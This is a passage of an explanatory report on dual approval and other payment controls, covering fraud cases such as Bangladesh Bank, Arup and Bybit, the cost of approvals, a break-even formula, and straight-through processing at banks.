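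The companies repaid old loans with new loans raised on new guarantees, so for years no lender complained. The deputy manager, who had stayed in the same department for about seven years, retired in 2017. When the companies asked for more guarantees in January 2018, his successors wanted cash as security. The companies replied that they had never had to provide any. The staff searched the ledger for the earlier guarantees and could not find them.

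A change of staff exposed this fraud, and the two-week holiday that the FDIC recommends is meant to expose fraud in the same way. Within days of the bank's disclosure, India's central bank ordered banks to tighten their Swift controls by fixed deadlines. The central bank said it had privately warned banks about misuse of Swift at least three times since August 2016. Connecting Swift to the ledger makes it much harder to send a guarantee that is never recorded, although two colluding employees could still send one that is.

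### Bangladesh Bank: approvals from stolen access

On 4 February 2016, thieves asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $951 million from an account held by Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They had used deceptive emails to get into Bangladesh Bank's network and reach the computers connected to Swift. The US Department of Justice, which charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, said the thieves then sent "fraudulently authenticated" messages.

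It is unclear how many of Bangladesh Bank's staff had to approve a payment or exactly how the thieves satisfied each step. But any such rule depends on the computer correctly identifying who is using it. If a company requires a third approver, thieves need to steal a third login, which may be easy for someone who already controls the network. The New York Fed could confirm only that the messages had come through Bangladesh Bank's Swift connection.

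| What happened to the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Thieves requested | $951 million |
| Never left the account in New York | $850 million |
| Went to Sri Lanka and came back | $20 million |
| Went to the Philippines | $81 million |
| Later recovered from the Philippines | $15 million |

The amounts requested and sent come from the 2021 US indictment described in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. Fortune (2016) reports that in the Philippines, about $30 million went in cash to a man who organised gambling trips, and the rest went to two casinos. The governor of Bangladesh Bank resigned.

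Luck helped save the $850 million. Many of the requests named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a US sanctions list because of an unrelated shipping company. The match led the New York Fed's staff to look more closely. The $20 million came back because the receiving bank in Sri Lanka stopped the transfer, according to PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, which draws on a US criminal complaint. Both checks happened outside Bangladesh Bank, on systems the thieves did not control.

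The thieves also disrupted reconciliation. PYMNTS reports that their software interfered with the bank's confirmations and its stored records of Swift messages. They chose the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, when few people were at work, and staff discovered the theft only after they fixed a broken printer. Reconciliation is most useful when one of the two records comes from an outside party, in this case the New York Fed.

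Nobody has settled whether insiders helped. In November 2026 a Dhaka court put off the deadline for the investigators' report for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

### Arup: colleagues on a video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The suspicion faded after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. They were all deepfakes, which Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made from public recordings.

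The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The employee later checked with head office and discovered the fraud.

It is unclear whether Arup required a second approver for these transfers. If it did, the approver did not stop them, perhaps believing the same story. A colleague who knew nothing of the call might have asked why a secret transaction needed 15 payments, but would probably have been reassured if the employee had said that the chief financial officer explained it face to face.

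The employee was right to want confirmation, but got it from a meeting the fraudsters had arranged. Several people on the call seemed to agree, but the fraudsters were behind all of them. Phoning the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have given better evidence than the video call, however many people appeared on it.

### Bybit: three signers and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of the currency ether in a "cold wallet", separate from the money it used for everyday withdrawals. The wallet released funds only after three people had signed with their own digital keys. This resembled the medieval chest with three locks, except that the keyholders did not have to meet.

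*A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, describes how, on 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. About half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say the ether was gone. The FBI attributed the theft to hackers backed by North Korea. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time, though Reuters' *Binance sees spike in withdrawals as exchange returns online* (2026) has since reported one of $6.3 billion.

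All three signers were genuine, and nobody had stolen their keys. The thieves had tampered with the web page of Safe, an outside company whose software Bybit used to arrange the signatures. Risky Bulletin reports that the altered page appeared on every signer's computer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes that the page probably showed the transfer Bybit intended, while the signatures approved a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

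The wallet devices or programs that held the signers' keys may have displayed some details of the real transaction, but these included long strings of code that a person cannot easily read. The false transaction also resembled a genuine one that Bybit had made in January. Rivas and colleagues say the signers trusted the web page and signed "blind", and advise companies to assume that people will often do this.

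A fourth signer using the same page would have helped little. Rivas and colleagues suggest signing devices that show the transaction in readable form, and a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers. They also suggest that Bybit could have run its own program to check each transaction against fixed rules. That program could have rejected an unusual instruction even with all three signatures attached, unless the thieves had tampered with the program too.

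The thieves soon spread the money across many accounts. Bybit (2026) says it has recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and other firms have frozen another $30.5 million, together about 5% of the loss. Cryptocurrency transfers have no equivalent of a bank's recall notice, which can reverse a completed payment, so a check before signing matters even more than it does for a bank.

### Calling back on a known number

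A call-back is a phone call to confirm a request before paying, made to a number the company already had. The second person's judgement is then based on information the fraudster does not control, which the approvers at Bybit and the employee at Arup did not have.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for company treasurers, surveyed 465 treasury staff in January 2026 about fraud in the previous year. Three-quarters of their organisations had faced attempted or successful payment fraud. AFP's *Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) includes their opinions of several defences against business email compromise.

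| Control | Organisations that use it | Rated "very effective" | Rated "somewhat effective" or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| A policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% | 9% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or other insecure messages | 91% | 53% | 12% |
| Senior manager's approval above a set amount | 94% | 52% | 15% |
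| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% | 22% |

Treasurers rated call-backs somewhat more highly than a senior manager's signature. This fits how the frauds work, since the senior manager may see only a convincing invoice. But the ratings are opinions rather than measured results, and a treasurer whose company has been lucky may think well of every control it has. Almost all these organisations also use both call-backs and senior approval, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

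Two respondents described how approval and verification can go wrong. In one case, a scammer took over a supplier's email account and sent false invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". The scammer also requested a change of bank details, which staff entered before the treasury department could confirm it. The approvers presumably had no reason to doubt invoices from the supplier's real email address.

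In the other case, staff did call, but they used the number in the fraudster's email. A computer error then kept the bank details from updating properly, so the money went to the real client. When the fraudster complained about not being paid, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. Staff spoke to the client only after that. A review of the paperwork might have counted the first phone call as a completed check.

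Shared knowledge can take the place of a known phone number. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received messages, then a phone call, from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asking for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question was an improvised version of the passcode in AFP's survey. It worked because the answer was not in any public recording, and it did not need a second approver.

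### Why successful checks rarely make the news

There are few published cases in which a named second approver stopped a fraud. The Sri Lankan transfer comes close, but it was checked at another bank, and the public probably knows about the transfer only because $81 million went missing in the same theft. If every request to the New York Fed had failed, Bangladesh Bank might have had little reason to publicise the attempt.

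An approver may not know that they have stopped a fraud. Suppose the hotel's manager declines a payment because the laundry's invoice looks odd. The software records a declined payment, and the clerk asks the supposed supplier for a better invoice. If no reply comes, the hotel may never find out whether the invoice was fraudulent or the laundry was just disorganised. The hotel has no loss to claim, and there is usually nothing for a court to decide.

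Studying only frauds that succeeded and were later discovered can make dual control look much less effective than it is. Suppose fraudsters send 100 false invoices to companies with second approvers, who stop 90 of them. Of the ten that succeed, six later come to light. Someone who studies those six cases will find that the approver failed every time. ACFE's fraud survey has the same limitation.

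The four undiscovered frauds distort the evidence the other way, by making the approvers look more effective. If the companies knew about all 90 frauds that failed but only six of those that succeeded, they would put their approvers' success rate at about 94% instead of 90%. Barings would have reported in 1993 that its controls were good, and its external auditor in Singapore described them as satisfactory for 1994.

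Deterrence is even harder to count. If a clerk decides against inventing a supplier because a manager checks the payments, there is no record of it. Some fraudsters may instead move to a company with weaker controls, which helps the first company but does not reduce fraud overall. To measure deterrence, a bank would have to introduce second approval at randomly chosen branches and compare their losses with those of its other branches over several years.

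AFP estimates that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed. Second approvers may have stopped only some of the other 80, since a clerk may delete a suspicious email or a bank may block the payment. AFP's respondents also can't report attempts that nobody noticed. Companies could improve the evidence with little effort by asking approvers to record why they declined a payment and what later happened to it.

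Companies that sell approval software have an interest in describing every declined payment as a prevented fraud, though many are duplicates or typing errors.

### Which frauds a second approver makes harder

A second approver is most useful against an employee acting alone. Someone in Leeson's position would find it much harder to hide a loss if a settlement clerk outside his control compared his trades with the exchange's records. The main evidence is that such frauds flourished where the second person was missing or had stopped checking. Nobody knows how many employees an attentive checker has deterred from fraud.

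A second approver hinders a thief who has stolen one password, but is much less of an obstacle to thieves who control the whole network, as they did at Bangladesh Bank. If a fraudster impersonates a supplier, the approver may well uncover the fraud by calling the supplier on a known number, but probably won't by comparing the payment with the fraudster's invoice.

A second approval does little to stop colleagues who collude, as the laboratory bribery games also suggest. It also doesn't help when all the approvers rely on the same screen and it shows false information, as happened with Bybit's three signers, or when a transaction never appears in the records they review. Punjab National Bank's head office would not have found the missing guarantees by assigning more people to read the ledger.

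Among the organisations in AFP's survey that had faced fraud, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and only 3% named an insider. Insiders' true share is probably higher, because they can hide their frauds more easily and companies are more likely to notice attacks from outside. Even so, a typical approver seems much more likely to meet a false supplier than a dishonest clerk. Against false suppliers, a company that already has a second approver would probably gain more from a reliable call-back than from a third signature.

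## What does a second approval cost?

Citi charges its business customers nothing extra for dual approval, according to Kayhan, but the customers still pay for someone's time to read each payment and for any losses caused by the wait. Reading an ordinary invoice probably costs a few dollars. The wait may cost nothing, or far more than the reading if the company misses a deadline. A second approval is worth paying for when a mistake would be large and hard to reverse, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how large the mistake would have to be.

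### The approver's time

There are few good measurements of how long people spend approving a payment, but wages allow a rough estimate of the cost. In June 2026, American employers paid an average of $49.46 per hour of a civilian employee's work, including benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The hotel's manager might need five minutes to find the laundry's invoice and compare it with the payment, which would cost $4.12 at that rate, but only thirty seconds to read the name and amount on the screen, which would cost 41 cents. A finance manager probably earns more than the average, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

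Companies more often measure the cost of handling an invoice from arrival to payment, which includes data entry, matching the invoice to an order and sending the money as well as approval. *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026) gives targets, rather than survey averages, from IOFM, a professional body for accounts payable staff. For a company that sells products and handles invoices manually, IOFM rates a cost of up to $5 per invoice as excellent and anything above $10 as fair or poor. With automation, those limits fall to $2 and $4.

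Average costs are harder to establish. APQC, a benchmarking organisation, reserves the figures in its *Accounts Payable Key Benchmarks* (2026) for members. Stealth Agents, an outsourcing company, quotes APQC's median as $6.00 across 4,821 companies. Two payment companies, Corpay and WEX, in *What does it cost to process an invoice?* (2026), cite the same 2025 report by the research firm Ardent Partners but give different averages, $10.89 and $9.40. The software company ProcureDesk attributes the $10.89 to APQC's most expensive quarter of companies, so Corpay may have mixed up two sources. All three sell products that promise to lower the cost, so they benefit from quoting a high average.

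For small purchases, paperwork can cost a lot relative to the price. GSA, the agency that runs the US government's payment cards, estimates in *Benefits of the Program* that using a card instead of a written purchase order saved $70 per transaction in 2022. The average card transaction was $480 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GSA's *Statistics and Reports*. GSA has an interest in promoting its cards. The $70 also covers the whole purchase order, so a second approval accounts for only part of it.

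### Missed discounts and late payments

Suppose the laundry offers the hotel 2% off for paying within ten days, with the full amount due in thirty. If the manager approves the £18,400 payment on day eleven, the hotel loses the £368 discount. Scheer puts the value of such a discount at about 37% a year, because a hotel that misses it in effect pays 2% to keep its money for another twenty days.

Paying late is often cheaper. US government agencies owe businesses 4.75% annual interest on late payments in the second half of 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Prompt Payment Interest Rate; Contract Disputes Act* (2026). At that rate, paying the laundry ten days late would cost about £24. But a supplier that often has to wait for payment may raise its prices or stop delivering.

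An agency that pays bills for others can protect itself against slow approvers by leaving late approvals out of its performance targets. The US Treasury's payment service does this, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Quarterly Performance Metrics* (2026). Its target for paying on time covers only bills that the customer approves at least five business days before they are due. Its target for discounts covers only approved invoices that arrive three business days ahead. In the fiscal year to June 2026, the service paid 100% of qualifying bills on time and took 98.3% of qualifying discounts. Neither figure counts bills that customers approved too late, so neither shows what slow approval costs.

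### Absent and overloaded approvers

A company with one approver cannot pay anyone while that person is ill. Kayhan's advice to nominate at least three approvers solves this, but each needs a login, some training and enough knowledge of the suppliers to notice a strange invoice. A stand-in without that knowledge can still approve payments but will notice fewer suspicious invoices.

An approver who is present can also have too much to read. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then head of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), required her own approval for every contract and grant above $100,000. The previous limit was $25 million. Executive Gov, a news site about government contracting, reported that her office should expect more than 5,100 contract actions a quarter. At five minutes each, reading them would take about six and a half hours every working day.

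Democratic staff on the Senate committee that oversees DHS (HSGAC) examined 1,062 spending requests from FEMA, the department's disaster agency. By 8 September, Noem had approved about 13% of them, after an average of three weeks. That average excludes requests that were still waiting, so the typical delay may have been longer. Requests connected with the July floods in Texas took 12 days on average, and the delayed ones included a contract for the call centre that survivors phoned.

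DHS denied that the rule had slowed its response, and a spokeswoman said Noem reviewed contracts within 24 hours. The department also said in August 2025 that the reviews had saved $10.7 billion. If that is right, the savings far exceeded the cost of reviewing the contracts, but they must be weighed against the harm from the delays. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, scrapped the rule in 2026. The secretary now reviews only contracts above $25 million, according to CBS News' *DHS scraps Noem policy requiring secretary's review of all contracts above $100,000*.

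In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, researchers who ran a field experiment with government purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, argue that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. They favour giving officers more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards, though they acknowledge that the freedom might attract dishonest people.

### Correct payments refused by mistake

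A checker can also refuse a good payment. The clerk then has to find out why and enter the payment again while the supplier waits. There seem to be no dependable figures on how often this happens, but even a careful checker may refuse more good payments than bad ones, because there are so many more good ones.

Suppose a bank makes 100,000 payments, 100 of them wrong, and the checker catches 72 of the errors. If the checker also refuses 0.5% of the correct payments, about 500 refusals, or seven out of eight, would be mistaken. At $30 of staff time each, the mistaken refusals would add only 15 cents to the average cost of approving a payment. But clerks could learn to treat a refusal as a nuisance and resubmit the same payment.

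Automatic matching of invoices to orders has a similar problem. By Scheer's rough benchmarks, 8% of invoices need a person's attention without automation, and 12–18% do with it. The software catches some mismatches that people overlooked, but it also stops invoices that an experienced clerk would have accepted as close enough.

### Firms too small to divide the work

The hotel needs three people so that different people enter, approve and reconcile payments. A firm with an owner and one bookkeeper has only two. If it makes 3,000 payments a year and each takes five minutes to check, that's 250 hours of work, too little to justify a full-time hire. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, 2,000 hours of a full-time private employee's work cost about $108,000. The owner usually has to check the payments or leave them unchecked.

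In ACFE's survey, cheque and payment tampering, in which an employee forges or diverts the company's own payments, featured in 18% of fraud cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 8% at larger ones. False billing featured in 28% and 18% respectively. These are shares of known frauds, so they don't show how likely a small firm is to suffer one. The median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more, but the same loss does much more harm to a small firm.

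An owner with little time can limit approvals to large payments and changes to suppliers' bank details. The bank can also send its statements straight to the owner or an outside accountant, so the bookkeeper is not the only person who sees them. Small thefts may then go unnoticed for a month, but a long-running fraud becomes harder to hide. BaFin makes a similar compromise by exempting very small banks from the two-vote rule.

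### When an approval pays for itself

An approval pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

e × k × A × u > L + D

Here e is the chance that the payment is wrong, k is the share of errors the checker catches, A is the amount at risk, and u is the share of that amount the company could not get back. L is the cost of the approver's labour, and D is the cost of delay, including the cost of refusing correct payments.

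Suppose 0.1% of a company's payments are wrong, and 20% of those errors are common-cause. A checker who misses all the common-cause errors and 10% of the others catches 72% of the total. Each approval costs $4 in labour, and delay costs nothing. If the company can recover none of a mistaken payment, a second approval breaks even at a payment of $4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.72), or about $5,600. Below that amount, the company would lose less money by accepting the errors. If it can recover 80%, only a fifth of the payment is at risk, and the break-even amount rises to about $27,800.

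The break-even payment depends on how many errors the checker catches. If the checker caught only 29%, the improvement hospitals got from a second nurse, the first break-even would rise from $5,600 to about $13,800. A quicker check doesn't necessarily lower the break-even. A 40-cent glance that catches 5% of errors breaks even at $8,000, so the careful $4 check, which breaks even at $5,600, is worth making on smaller payments.

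The amount at risk can also differ from the amount on the invoice. If the clerk types £184,000 instead of £18,400, the hotel overpays by nine times what it owed. An approval limit based on the figure entered will at least send that payment to the manager.

### Why limits rise with recoverability

The same $4 check has very different break-even amounts depending on how much the company could get back.

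| Share the company could recover | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $5,600 |
| 50% | $11,100 |
| 80% | $27,800 |
| 95% | $111,100 |

A company therefore has good reason to set different limits for different kinds of payment. It can let one person move large sums between its own accounts, where a mistake is easy to reverse, and still require a second person for a modest wire to a new supplier abroad. The limit for a regular supplier can fall between the two.

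Fraud needs a lower limit than honest error. In ACFE's survey, 56% of the organisations recovered nothing, 29% part of the loss and 15% all of it. Even recovering all the money takes staff time and lawyers, as Citibank found with the Revlon lenders.

A change to a supplier's record puts every later payment to that supplier at risk. If the hotel pays the laundry £18,400 a month, that is £220,800 a year, so the change warrants a second approval even when each payment is small.

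### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out any effect the approver has on the error rate. If dishonest clerks would double the share of bad payments from 0.1% to 0.2% without an approver, and nothing is recoverable, the break-even falls from $5,600 to about $2,300. If instead clerks would take more care without an approver and halve the share to 0.05%, the break-even rises to about $18,200. Most companies don't know which effect is stronger in their own office.

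Averages also understate the danger of rare, huge losses. For theft and misuse of assets, the largest category in ACFE's survey, the median loss was $100,000 but the mean was $1,224,000, even after ACFE trimmed the most extreme cases. A large bank can absorb such a loss, but a small firm might close, so it should require a second approval for some payments that the formula would exempt.

A fixed limit gives people a reason to stay just under it. After Noem's rule began, parts of DHS awarded 11 contracts for between $99,999 and $99,999.99, some of which POGO's *$99,999 DHS Contracts Balloon Under Kristi Noem's Directive* describes as apparent attempts to avoid her review. Axios' *The $1 workaround to Kristi Noem's accountability pledge* (2025) reports only seven contracts for $99,999 in the previous ten years. DHS told the Washington Examiner that the 11 were for "routine operational needs"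 (*DHS skirts Noem accountability vow by awarding contracts $1 under threshold*), which may well be true. Axios' *The contracting mess Noem's leaving behind at DHS* (2026) reports that several suppliers billed in $99,999 contracts just to get paid, so slow approval can also lead honest people to work around a limit.

Companies can respond by adding up payments to the same supplier before applying the limit, or by sending a few small payments for approval at random. If they lower the limit for everything instead, a manager who has to read hundreds of small payments may miss more of the large errors. People who approve prompt after prompt stop checking closely, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue" in the supervision of AI agents.

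### Amdahl's law

Automation can greatly speed up the rest of a payment run without shortening the wait for approval. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the limit on the overall speedup. If a share s of the original time can't be shortened and everything else becomes N times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N) times faster. However large N gets, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/s.

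Suppose a payment run takes eight hours, and staff spend two of them waiting for approval. The wait is a quarter of the time, so automating everything else can at most quadruple the speed. If software does the other six hours' work ten times faster, that work takes 36 minutes and the whole run takes 2 hours 36 minutes, which is about three times faster. Further automation could then save at most 36 minutes, while halving the wait would save an hour.

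Medius, which sells invoice software, reports that its best customers take 2.1 days to process an invoice that has no purchase order, including an average of one day for approval. If approval still took a day, making every other step instant would cut the total time by only about half.

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up, and real gains may be much smaller. In experiments with teams of AI agents, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the speed-up stayed significantly below this limit even on easily divided tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI, treating human effort as the part that doesn't get faster. It also mentions a counterargument, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use the extra speed to do more work in the same time. For payments, that works only if the additional payments don't all need the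 same approver.

### When payments can wait

Much of the waiting does no harm. If the laundry's invoice is due in thirty days, with no discount for paying early, the manager can approve it on day three or day twenty and the money can leave on the same date. Stealth Agents says small businesses may wait several days for the owner's approval and still hold the payment until it is due.

Waiting for a second approval can do serious harm when something else depends on the payment. A supplier may refuse to release goods, or a property sale may fall through because the buyer's payment missed the bank's cut-off time. A company with such payments needs an approver on call, or a limit high enough that its usual payments don't need a second approval.

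A second approval also causes delays when payments arrive faster than people can read them. An approver who spends five minutes on each payment can handle 12 an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the queue grows by three an hour and reaches 24 by the end of an eight-hour day. The company can clear a temporary backlog overnight, but if payments keep arriving too fast, the backlog grows every day until the company adds approvers, checks fewer payments or lets people check less carefully.

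AI agents could make such backlogs more common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can produce more work than people can properly review, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. How much this matters depends on the workload. If an agent prepares 20 invoices a day for payment next week, one manager can check them in under two hours and the wait does no harm. If it prepares 100 an hour, the company needs nine approvers to keep up, at five minutes per invoice.

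## How did banks come to process payments without manual approval?

A large bank handles far too many payments for an employee to spend five minutes on each. Banks therefore adopted straight-through processing (STP), in which a transaction goes from entry to settlement without manual intervention. Software checks each payment against fixed rules and stored records, and staff see only the ones that fail. The Global Treasurer's *Optimising efficiency* (2016) also includes reconciliation in STP, so that ideally nobody at the bank has to handle a payment after the customer starts it.

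### Re-keying, bank review and the customer's approval

A bank that says it has automated its payments may have removed re-keying, its own manual review, or both. Neither change removes the customer's dual approval.

If the hotel sent its instructions on paper, a bank employee had to re-key the £18,400 payment to the laundry, and perhaps a colleague checked it. When the hotel's clerk enters the payment on the bank's website, the same data can go all the way to the laundry's bank without bank staff typing it again.

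In a payment system without manual review, software checks whether the account has enough money and whether the payment breaks any rule, and no bank employee looks at the payment before the bank sends it.

The hotel can still require its manager to approve what the clerk entered. The judges in the Choice Escrow case made the same distinction. They counted the customer's refusal to use dual control against it, but did not expect the bank's staff to read every wire.

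A bank's straight-through processing (STP) rate is the percentage of transactions that need no manual intervention. Experian's *What does straight through processing STP mean to you* explains that each party starts counting from a different point. A clearing house, which passes payments between banks, starts when it receives an instruction from the payer's bank, so it could report a rate of 99% even if two people at every company had approved every payment.

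### From message to settlement

Systems differ, but a typical payment goes through these steps:

1. The bank puts the payment into a structured message, with separate fields for the amount, currency, names, addresses and account numbers.
2. Software checks that the required fields are filled in and that the account number is possible. For an IBAN, the international account number used for euro payments, it moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides by 97. The remainder must be 1. Mistyping any one digit changes the remainder, so the software always catches that error.
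3. It compares the payment with stored records to see whether the users who entered and approved it had the authority to do so, and whether the same payment has already gone out.
4. It checks the customer's limits and balance, and may compare the names with sanctions lists.
5. The bank posts the payment, which means recording it in the ledger and taking the money from the hotel's account.
6. The two banks settle, usually through accounts at a central bank, and the laundry's bank credits the laundry.

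A payment that fails a check goes to the exception queue, the list of transactions that a person must examine.

The software cannot verify that the hotel owes the laundry £18,400. A payment redirected to a thief's account can also pass every step, because that account number is valid too.

### What happens in the exception queue

An employee working through the queue might add a missing postcode, ask the customer what a payment is for, or decide that someone with the same name as a sanctioned person is a different person. Problems with the recipient's name and address were the most common cause of delay or failure, at 21%, in a survey reported in DigiconAsia's *In one survey, the average cost per STP delay or failure*. Almost three-quarters of respondents still checked those details by hand.

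The queue directs staff to the payments most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million daily payments contain errors, and the software flags 50,000 payments, including 800 of the bad ones. Staff will find an error in about one of every 63 flagged payments, compared with one in 1,000 if they checked payments at random. But the other 200 bad payments go out without review.

Repairing an exception can also create a new error. Citi's $81 trillion credit happened when an employee re-entered payments that a sanctions check had blocked. Someone who repairs a payment in effect becomes its maker, so a bank that lets the same person release the payment has no checker for one of its riskier tasks.

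### Matching the order, the delivery record and the invoice

Companies have also automated part of their own approval process. In a three-way match, accounting software compares an invoice with the order and the delivery record, and approves the invoice for payment if all three agree.

Suppose the hotel's purchasing manager ordered the washing of 9,200 sheets at £2 each. Housekeeping counted 9,200 clean sheets on delivery, and the laundry billed for 9,200 at £2, or £18,400. The software compares the invoice's price with the order and its quantity with the delivery record. If housekeeping had counted only 9,000 sheets, the invoice would be £400 too high and would go to a person.

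The match is useful because three independent parties made the records. The laundry cannot charge for missing sheets unless housekeeping miscounts or colludes. But a clerk who can create both the order and the delivery record can invent a supplier and make all three documents agree. The hotel therefore still needs segregation of duties, which software can enforce by blocking any one login from doing both jobs.

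Someone still has to decide that the hotel needs 9,200 clean sheets and that £2 is a fair price. The match only checks the invoice against that decision. If the purchasing manager had typed £20 by mistake and the laundry billed at that price, the invoice would still pass. The match also doesn't cover the laundry's bank details, so it would miss a change to the account number.

Companies usually accept small differences so that a few pence don't hold up an invoice. With a tolerance of 1%, the laundry could add £184 to each of these bills without anyone noticing. An electricity bill normally has no order or delivery record to match it against, so it may still need a manager's approval.

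### Why a few percentage points matter

A payment has to pass every stage to go straight through, so small failure rates add up. If each of five stages passes 99% of payments and their failures are independent, about 95% pass all five:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

To reach 99% overall, each stage would have to pass about 99.8%. But the same bad address may fail at several stages, in which case fewer payments fail in total and the overall rate is between 95% and 99%.

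If a hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day, raising the share processed without manual approval from 95% to 99% cuts the exceptions from 50,000 to 10,000. If each exception takes five minutes, the bank saves about 3,300 staff hours a day, the work of more than 400 people. Going from 99% to 99.9% would save only another 750 hours a day.

A high rate may mean that the payments are accurate or that the checks are weak, since a bank could reach 100% by switching the checks off. A checker's low rejection rate is ambiguous in the same way.

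Published straight-through processing (STP) rates for real payments vary widely, and many come from companies with something to sell. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, for example, sells payment data. Its *Prioritize A2A Payments Performance With Fast Payments Solutions* (2023) puts the average global STP rate as low as 26%, in a discussion of cross-border payments, and the average fee for each rejected or repaired payment at $12. DigiconAsia reports a similar figure of $12.10 for a delay or failure. Finextra's *Curbing the cost of payment failures with straight through processing* repeats an estimate by Accuity, another data company, that failed payments cost the global economy $118.5 billion in 2020.

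According to *A look back on Money 20/20 Europe 2024*, by the payment company Wise, 60% of cross-border payments between businesses need manual work, which can take 15 to 20 minutes. Wise attributes the 60% figure to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. If these figures are right, five minutes per exception is too low for these payments.

Swift's figures in *Spotlight on Speed* (2026), however, show that half of the payments on its network reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds and three-quarters within ten minutes. Staff are unlikely to have worked on many of these along the way. But the times exclude manual work done before a payment enters the network or after it reaches the recipient's bank.

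### Volume, settlement times and message standards

Banks would have struggled to keep manual review even if it had cost less. In the euro area alone, customers made 10.1 billion instant payments in 2025, 73% more than the year before, according to the *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) from the European Payments Council, which writes the rulebooks for euro transfers. Spending five minutes reviewing each payment would have taken more than 400,000 full-time employees.

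Meanwhile, the time available to correct errors in securities trades has shrunk. American investors had five business days to settle a share trade until 1995, three until 2017, two until May 2024, and have had one since. If two brokers' records of a trade differ, their staff now have hours rather than days to find the discrepancy.

Software can check a payment only if it can identify each piece of data. Swift's older messages often put addresses in free text, whereas ISO 20022, the newer international standard, has labelled fields for the street, town and country. In August 2026 Swift said that banks send more than 98% of payment instructions in the new format.

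A new format does not by itself make the data tidy. *Cross-Border Payments Face Key SWIFT Deadline* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that 61.2% of payments in April still had an unstructured address for the payer. A manager at Lloyds told Ritchie that companies often have the information but store it inconsistently across systems. Swift had planned to stop accepting unstructured addresses in November 2026. In August, it postponed the change without setting a new date, after large parts of the industry said they would not be ready, according to PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps*.

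If an address is unlabelled text, sanctions screening software may raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking Havana Road in London for a place in Cuba. Ritchie cites industry estimates that 5% to 10% of payments raise a sanctions alert that a person has to review. Labelled fields should reduce that share.

A false alarm is occasionally useful, as the match on "Jupiter" was in the Bangladesh Bank theft. With better-labelled addresses, the software might not have flagged Jupiter, which was only a street name, and the thieves might have stolen more. That is a poor reason to keep messy data, but it shows that people reviewing one problem sometimes find another, which a narrower automatic check cannot do.

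### The EU's ten-second deadline

The EU has made fast processing compulsory through *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation. A bank that offers ordinary euro transfers must also offer instant ones to all its customers, day and night, and may not charge more for them. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant payments by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies have until 9 January 2027 to receive them and 9 July 2027 to send them. Salvador reported in December that these deadlines still stood (*EU banks outside the euro area face a January deadline*, 2026).

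When the payer's bank receives the order, it checks that the payment can go ahead, sets the money aside and immediately sends the payment on. The recipient's bank must make the money available and confirm this within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state.

A bank employee cannot examine a payment in ten seconds, so an exception queue is useless. The payment either passes the automatic checks or fails.

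The customer can still take as long as it likes to approve a payment. If the hotel were in Dublin and owed its laundry €18,400, the clerk could enter the payment on Monday and the manager could approve it on Thursday. The ten seconds would presumably start on Thursday, because the bank would have no order to carry out until the manager approved the draft. If the hotel sent a batch, each payment would have its own ten seconds, starting when the bank separated it from the batch.

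The manager's approval may matter more than before, because a thief who receives money in ten seconds can move it on before anyone notices. The break-even rule justifies a second approval at smaller amounts when a company is less likely to get its money back.

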